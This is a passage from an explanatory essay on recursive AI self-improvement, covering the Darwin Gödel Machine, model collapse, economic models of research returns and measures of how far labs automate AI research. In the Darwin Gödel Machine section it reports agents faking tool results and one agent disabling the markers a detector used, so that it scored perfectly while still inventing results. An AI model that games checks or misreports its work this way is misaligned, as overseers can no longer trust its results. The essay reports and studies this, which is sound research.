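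They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision that it could not foresee. They also prove a version for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, but they must assume that these decisions will not work against each other, which comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. They call all their results preliminary sketches. Using probability removes Löb's particular obstacle, but nobody has yet given a general account of when a machine should trust a successor more capable than itself.

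### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem, another result from logic, seems to be an obstacle to recognizing improvement. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Reaching a certain level of performance is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no machine can have a method that sorts all possible successors into better and worse without ever making a mistake or failing to answer.

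The theorem allows a machine to judge particular successors, because it concerns methods that must work for every possible program, including those written to defeat the judge. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. A designer can also ask a narrower question, for example by running a new program on 200 tasks, stopping each attempt after an hour and counting the successes. This always gives an answer, but only about those tasks and that time limit.

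Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a new version is an improvement. If it is better at chess and worse at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game matters. Yampolskiy also doubts that anyone knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. This doubt does not apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A weak chess player can see who won a game between two masters, but may not be able to tell which of two research plans is better.

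### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces proofs with tests. Each agent is a language model plus the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and the agents rewrite only this software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files, and ran the system for 80 rounds.

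1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but even a poor agent has some chance.
2. A separate language model reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own software.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
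5. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive allows for changes that raise the score only later. On the way to the best agent, the score fell below the parent's twice before it rose again.

The team tested agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which involves fixing problems in existing software, and Polyglot, which involves coding in several programming languages. To find out what mattered, the researchers also ran one version in which the original agent did all the rewriting and another that kept only the latest agent. The table gives the percentage of sampled tasks that the best agents solved.

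| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent does all the rewriting | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The version in which the original agent did all the rewriting improved at first and then levelled off. About 33% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51% in the full system. This suggests that later agents were better at making agents, as recursive improvement requires. It is modest evidence against Zhang and colleagues' judgement that no system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

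Most of the changes were sensible but not profound. The system learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model, so they were not just adjustments to the quirks of one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved software solved 59.5%.

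One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the simpler versions. Better agents generally cost more to run, so part of the improvement may come from spending more on each task. The best agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial agents of the time.

People chose the tests, the rule for selecting parents and the instructions for diagnosing failures in advance. Most importantly, the language model never changed. The researchers suggest that future agents might retrain it, but they did not try this. The experiment shows that a machine can design a more capable version of the software around a language model, but not that it can design a more capable language model, which is a much larger part of building a successor.

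Some other systems have fewer of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to change themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on whole families of related agents. This makes sense, because an agent that solves many tasks may not produce good successors.

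### A better score without a better ability

A test shows only that the successor did well on the test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example of this in a separate experiment. The language model in their agents sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result instead of running the command. For example, it would write that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this fault.

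To detect when a model was faking tool use, researchers had the software insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent earned a perfect score after only two rounds of changes because it stopped recording the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. It still invented results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a system that selected agents by score would have chosen the wrong one.

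The researchers caught this cheating by reading the changes to the code. They had already hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Reading the code is practical for a few hundred lines, but would be much harder if a machine rewrote an entire training system. Yampolskiy adds that errors that don't affect performance are hard to notice and may build up over generations until something fails.

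Testing is still useful. The agents that improved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, which they had not seen during the search, so they had learned something more general than how to pass one test. A second test that the system has not been optimized for can check for this, but it also becomes less reliable if designers repeatedly use it to choose between successors.

### Training on a model's own output

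A successor may also get worse because of its training data. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which successive generations of a model learn from the output of earlier ones and gradually lose variety. Suppose a rare word appears in one text out of every thousand, and a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the successor never sees it and cannot pass it on. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way, much like the degeneration that von Neumann expected below his threshold.

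If the laboratory keeps the original texts in the training data, the word can't vanish like this. But mixing original and generated text doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues, also from 2024, which found that even a tiny share of generated material could cause a form of collapse in which more data no longer improved the model.

These results are a warning about output that nobody checks, but training a model on its own output can work very well when there is a reliable way to judge it. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and didn't degenerate, because the rules determined who had won each one. Mathematics and programming problems can also provide reliable feedback when a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to check whether an essay is wise or a business plan is sound.

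Experiments on self-correction fit this explanation. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, stopped producing gains after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that without outside feedback, language models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones can correct themselves. But any model that cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one has no way to choose the better material for its successor.

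### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's. They think a system can keep improving without human help only if it can introspect, which they define as simulating its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Their definition does not require consciousness.

The mathematical part starts with programs that print their own code. Such a program works like von Neumann's machine, with a stored description and a part that uses it. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that programs can obtain and use their own code in this way. Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. They then prove several things about programs of this kind:

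- Such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites, and no part of its own code is permanently protected from change.
- A finite system that can make any chosen change to itself, without receiving its own code from outside, must contain a description of itself and a part that interprets it.
- No general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, which follows from Rice's theorem.
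- If the program accepts only rewrites that it has proved beneficial, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

The first result implies that a safety rule cannot be permanent if it exists only in the program's own code, because some series of rewrites would remove it. People who want a lasting rule must enforce it from outside, where the program cannot change it.

But being able to reach every program is much weaker than being able to improve, and the proof gives no practical way to find better programs. In the proof, the program can accept every change and work through all possible texts in order of length, so it will eventually reach a brilliant successor, along with an enormous number of useless ones. Finding one particular text of 1,000 bits, about 125 letters, could take around 10³⁰¹ steps.

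Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a conjecture. They have not proved that systems below it must degenerate or that systems above it will improve. They also review experiments on current language models and conclude that the models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. Models can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but studies conflict on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. These findings describe current models and do not test the conjecture.

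The conjecture also depends on what counts as improving without help. The proof about self-description excludes systems that receive their own code from outside. In a laboratory, however, a model can read the training software from a shared disk, change it and start a new training run without simulating itself or understanding the billions of numbers in its own network. Zhang and colleagues would say that such a system still relies on outside support. That may be true, but the support could be a file server and an automatic test, with no person involved.

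Yampolskiy similarly suggests that a mind may always be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. A system that had to improve by editing its own mind might well run into this limit, but a designer can build a successor without first understanding its own mind. People do not understand their own brains nearly well enough to redesign them, yet they have built programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go.

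## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

An improvement in AI gives researchers a better tool but leaves them with ideas that are harder to find, and progress speeds up only if the first effect is stronger. Chalmers assumes in his proportionality thesis that the gains do not shrink, while Thorstad expects the growing difficulty to outweigh the benefit of better tools. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky thought the central issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Economists try to measure this with a model of research.

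### A model of research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of compute. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Software then improves at the speed

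dS/dt = c · S^(1−β) · R^λ

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.7, doubling them makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7).

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the same researchers' growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. Suppose a team makes its software 40% more efficient each year. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same team will improve it by about 28% a year if β = 0.5 and by 20% if β = 1.

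So far the researchers are people, and their number does not depend on S. Now suppose machines do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R doubles whenever S does. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

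The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling research makes the software four times as efficient, which is more than enough for the next doubling of research. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

The table shows two cases with λ = 0.7 in which the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

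| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) | β = 1 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 27.6 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| 20th | 0.9 months | 52 years |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before when r is 1.4, and about 23% more when r is 0.7. Progress continues in the slower case, but ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 30 years instead of just under six.

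### Why the model reaches infinity

As in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, the shrinking doubling times in the faster case add up to a finite total, 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. In the equation, the software becomes infinitely efficient in less than eight years. Real software could not do this, because the hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds, too little time to train and test a new model.

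*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the mathematical version of this objection. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real system improves in rounds of designing, training and testing, and each round takes time. Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

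The value of r may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms may have much more room to improve. If r fell below 1 after ten doublings, progress would then slow down, but the software would already be about a thousand times as efficient. Progress speeds up for as long as r stays above 1, which could matter enormously even if it lasts only a few years.

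### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. He estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has multiplied by about 2.5 each year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 0.92 divided by 0.86, so r is 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep progress from slowing.

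He compares this figure with earlier ones from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times of efficiency by field | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
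| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the ranges include values above 1, and most also include values below it. The chess estimate is the lowest, but chess programs are rather weak evidence about language models. On this evidence, an r slightly above 1 is more plausible than one slightly below, but the difference between those values is smaller than the error in any of the estimates.

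The growth of efficiency is especially hard to measure. One of the studies that Tadepalli uses tracked the price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for better hardware, it found that efficiency grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. Another study, by Gundlach and colleagues, retrained old types of network with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but most of this came from changes that help more in larger training runs. The other changes made training only about 2.6 times as efficient over that period.

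This finding weakens the case for an explosion on a fixed number of chips, because laboratories could no longer get more out of such methods by training larger models. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they had expected a fixed amount, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs.

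People often cite Bloom and colleagues (2020) as evidence against an explosion. The study found that ideas get harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth takes more and more research. This means that β is greater than zero, but not that r is less than 1. Chip research effort grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a figure Thorstad cites against Bostrom, which is about four doublings. If computing power doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of computing power, so r was about 5.

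There was no explosion because faster chips did not bring a proportionate increase in chip researchers, whom companies had to hire. The prediction about AI depends on software replacing those researchers, so it matters a great deal whether some of the work still needs them.

### Work that machines cannot do

Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks can be generalized. However much machines speed up a share p of the work, the whole becomes at most 1/(1−p) times as fast. That limit is 5 times for 80% of the work and 20 times for 95%. If machines do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it becomes about 3.6 times as fast.

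Doing more of the automated work can often partly make up for a shortage of human work, but the formula assumes that it can't. For example, a laboratory with few people who are good at choosing experiments could run more experiments and choose them less carefully. Tadepalli's model allows for this. Under his main assumption about how easily tasks replace each other, the limit rises from 5 to about 62 when machines can do 80% of the tasks, and from 20 to about 2,200 when they can do 95%. These figures assume unlimited compute, and his assumption comes from a model of automation throughout the economy, not from measurements of AI research, so they mainly show how much the simple formula depends on its strict assumption.

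In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen while people still do some of the research, but only if two things happen quickly enough. The share of tasks that only people can do must keep shrinking, or people will hold up the work. AI must also become more efficient, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

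His 1.07 is the estimate for efficiency. To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. He calculates from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI systems that each doubling of this horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1. But the test tasks may include fewer very long or vague problems than real research does.

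Tadepalli then ran 200,000 trials in which he varied all his inputs within plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect what people have published. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the trials, which he considers a more reliable result. If he is right, it is most useful to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

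Tadepalli counts the compute needed to run automated researchers but leaves out the compute needed for their experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Experiments that need compute

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train networks still has to train some networks to find out whether it works. On a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers cannot run more experiments of a given size than a thousand can. They could choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. Whether limited compute would prevent an explosion depends on how far this can make up for not running more or larger experiments.

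Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which laboratories increase compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The elasticity changes what an explosion requires:

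- If it is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r is greater than 1.
- If it is below 1, fixed compute eventually holds back any number of researchers. Growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.
- If it is exactly 1, the requirement is that λ times the weight of labour in research is greater than β. In the earlier example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth would no longer accelerate if compute had a weight of more than about 29%.

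Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two analyses gave opposite results. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, meaning that one can easily replace the other. When they counted experiments close in size to the most advanced models, it was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

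The answers differ because compute became cheaper while models became much larger. Compute prices fell sharply relative to wages, and laboratories used far more compute per employee, so they seemed to be replacing labour with compute. But a near-full-size experiment needed so much more compute that its cost rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not use labour instead.

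It is not clear which version is right. The second is more realistic if a method has to work on a large model before anybody can trust it. It would be too pessimistic if automated researchers became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

The data are also too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, as a press report had said of OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-full-size experiments, which is one of the quantities in the second analysis. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The size of the ratio does not affect the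 results if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and eight other economists combine these considerations in a series of models. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in so many ways. Instead, they ask when AI progress would have a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the compute for training stayed the same.

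They draw each model as a diagram of arrows. The strength of an arrow is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and the strength of a loop is the product of its arrows' strengths. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, for example by making them harder to find. Progress accelerates if the core loop's strength plus this direct effect is greater than 1.

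The more detailed models show how a loop can weaken. Research may run short of human judgement, data or any of several kinds of compute. AI may also be good at improving some algorithms but not others. If a program has two steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the program becomes only about twice as efficient. The result is a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other step.

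An acceleration might also be narrow, which fits Reed's argument that AI companies lack practice data for most jobs. The core loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that people who expect fast progress think this stage will be relatively easy to automate, partly because the experts are readily available. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, though an advanced narrow system might discover a learning method that broadens the progress.

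The authors then estimate whether the core loop is strong enough.

1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about 7 points.
3. To sustain itself, the loop must turn those 7 points into three times as much research effort. That takes about 15% more effort for each point.
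4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

Since 9% is less than 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The calculation probably overstates the loop's strength, because it uses the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and because that estimate covers only the work of people, which is just part of research. If the true gain were twofold, the result would be about 4% a point instead of 9%.

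However, 9% is an average, and the authors think the effect of each point is growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If recent points had a much larger effect than earlier ones, the loop could be close to the threshold even though the average is below it. In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

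In a July 2026 experiment, researchers set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents may have found the easy improvements and been unable to find the harder ones. Their results came from a single run, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it illustrates how a large amount of automated effort can add less than we would expect from the number of agents.

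### Naam's estimate and the replies

Ramez Naam, who in 2010 used Intel as an example of a self-improving company, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He still expects very fast progress and thinks AI will eventually be able to improve itself without people, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

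Part of his evidence is that AI does worse in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested about four hours. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists his other main arguments, which are that each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last, that continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

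Naam's estimate and the 9% figure are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI had made research only 1.4 times as productive over those 16 points, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give about 2% a point, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which self-reports measure poorly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon provided evidence against the claim that progress was not accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times for the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It saw no major shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it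 is not confident in this conclusion because its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses of the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The tests are also mostly tasks with clear answers, where AI has made the most progress.

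People have drawn very different conclusions from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi emphasizes that METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an employee of OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute the gains to Anthropic's spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the gains, but this answers only part of the objection, because laboratories also buy compute for experiments and for running AI assistants.

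Even if AI did double the pace, the loop may not sustain itself. Giving every researcher an assistant that doubles their output speeds a laboratory up once. If r is below 1, progress will then slow again unless the laboratory adds chips, staff or a better assistant. Evidence that r is above 1 would have to show the pace still rising without more chips or staff, and laboratories have been adding both. METR's findings are therefore good evidence against Naam's claim that nothing had changed, but much weaker evidence against his estimate of how far the loop is from sustaining itself.

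Noahpinion also describes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work faster and for longer hours. With λ = 0.7, this would make progress about 15 times as fast at first. That speedup would be dramatic whatever the value of r, but whether it lasted would depend on how quickly ideas became harder to find.

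The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Their finding is a good reason to reject any forecast that ignores diminishing returns. As with computer chips, though, rising costs do not show that r is below 1, because the gains may still grow faster than the effort behind them.

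### Chips, energy and factories

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, which makes sense over a few months. Over several years, better AI can also earn money, which its owners can spend on more chips, experiments and data. Cunningham and colleagues call these economic feedback loops. One version works through a single company's revenue, and another through the whole economy.

These loops add to the software loop. If the software loop has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself and the economic loops have 50%, neither is enough alone, but together they are. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion driven only by software, but not a slower acceleration that also involved hardware.

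The single-company version of the loop already exists in a simple form, since AI companies earn more as their models improve and spend more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. But investors who expect future profits have paid for much of this growth, so it does not show that the loop can pay for itself. Spending on chips also cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

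The economic loops are also slower, because they depend on new chip factories and data centres, which need land, electricity and permission. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States because of local opposition. AI might design better chips and power stations within weeks, but people would still have to build them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to industry in general. Its model of research combines thinking with physical work and equipment, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development in American data. At that weight, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories and equipment produces only about 126 times as much research. The weight is a rough guess, because labour includes physical work as well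 as thinking. The paper predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry grows faster and faster. This would remove the shortage of equipment, but only as quickly as people or robots could build the factories.

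## How much of AI design machines do today

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development depends partly on how much of the work machines already do, and nobody measures that share directly. AI companies count code, working hours or tasks, and outsiders mostly test agents on small research problems. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good predicted, while others see people using a new tool in research they still run.

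### Scales of automation

Duan, Liu and colleagues, the Chinese researchers who wrote about "the last AI built by humans", grade whole systems on five levels, published in September 2026. The levels depend largely on how much a system decides for itself. Live Science reports that people lead the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, a system finds its own weaknesses and chooses how to deal with them, and eventually it also improves its method of self-improvement. A system that wrote all of a laboratory's code but only followed instructions would presumably rank low.

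The research organization Epoch AI grades tasks by how much of the work AI does, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

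Suppose a training run is unusually slow. At AL3, an engineer might tell an agent which parts of the program to time, then look at the results and ask for a particular fix. At AL4, the engineer would ask the agent to find and fix the problem, and would then check the agent's work. At AL5, the agent would notice the problem and fix it without being asked.

A takeover of design would require something like AL5 for every task, including deciding what to do next. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want any claim that AI improves itself autonomously to specify how much people are still involved, and where. They add that AI can do a growing share of the research without starting sustained self-improvement, because a better component doesn't necessarily make the whole system better at research.

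No known system comes close to the top of either scale. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and that several leading laboratories say it generates most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

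The laboratories choose what to disclose. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much work the laboratories have automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from ideas that AI generated. Outsiders know least about the last of these, which would be the closest measure of how much design AI does.

### What the laboratories count

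Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The 80% figure excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more when these are included. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

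OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August, agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less time in total than the staff. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

In the same post, on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The agents still often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

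OpenAI says that success rates on these tasks generally rose between January and July. Naam, who took his estimate of 15 minutes for reliable unaided work from OpenAI's results, saw hardly any upward trend in the same chart. Both can be right, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a researcher had to correct the agent along the way. Agents could therefore have succeeded more often without becoming much more independent.

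On 17 September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch's scale to different kinds of research and engineering work. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

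### Why these figures are not shares of design

The 26% and 80% figures don't measure the share of AI design work that machines now do, or how much work has passed to them from people. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, 160 lines are not attributed to Claude, so the engineer could be writing more code than before. In practice engineers probably write much less than those 160 lines, because the remainder also includes code from other automatic tools and some of Claude's own work that Anthropic failed to track.

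Part of the increase is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed. Such work is useful, but it adds to what people did before rather than replacing it.

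Working time is just as misleading. If agents work 3.1 days for every human day, they account for about 76% of the total hours. Yet high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced. If a researcher takes a minute to decide that an idea is worth trying and an agent then spends two days trying it, the agent accounts for nearly all the working time.

The 26% in Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring responsibility, but at AL4 a person still chooses the task and supervises it. Claude needed close direction for most of the remaining work. If one person supervises ten projects that Claude leads, all ten count towards the share, even though a person decided to start each one. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks, so rating errors would affect the result.

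The companies report all these figures about themselves. High figures may impress investors, and low ones may reassure regulators. METR reviewed one potentially reassuring report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, partly because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had done so well on most autonomy tests that they were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

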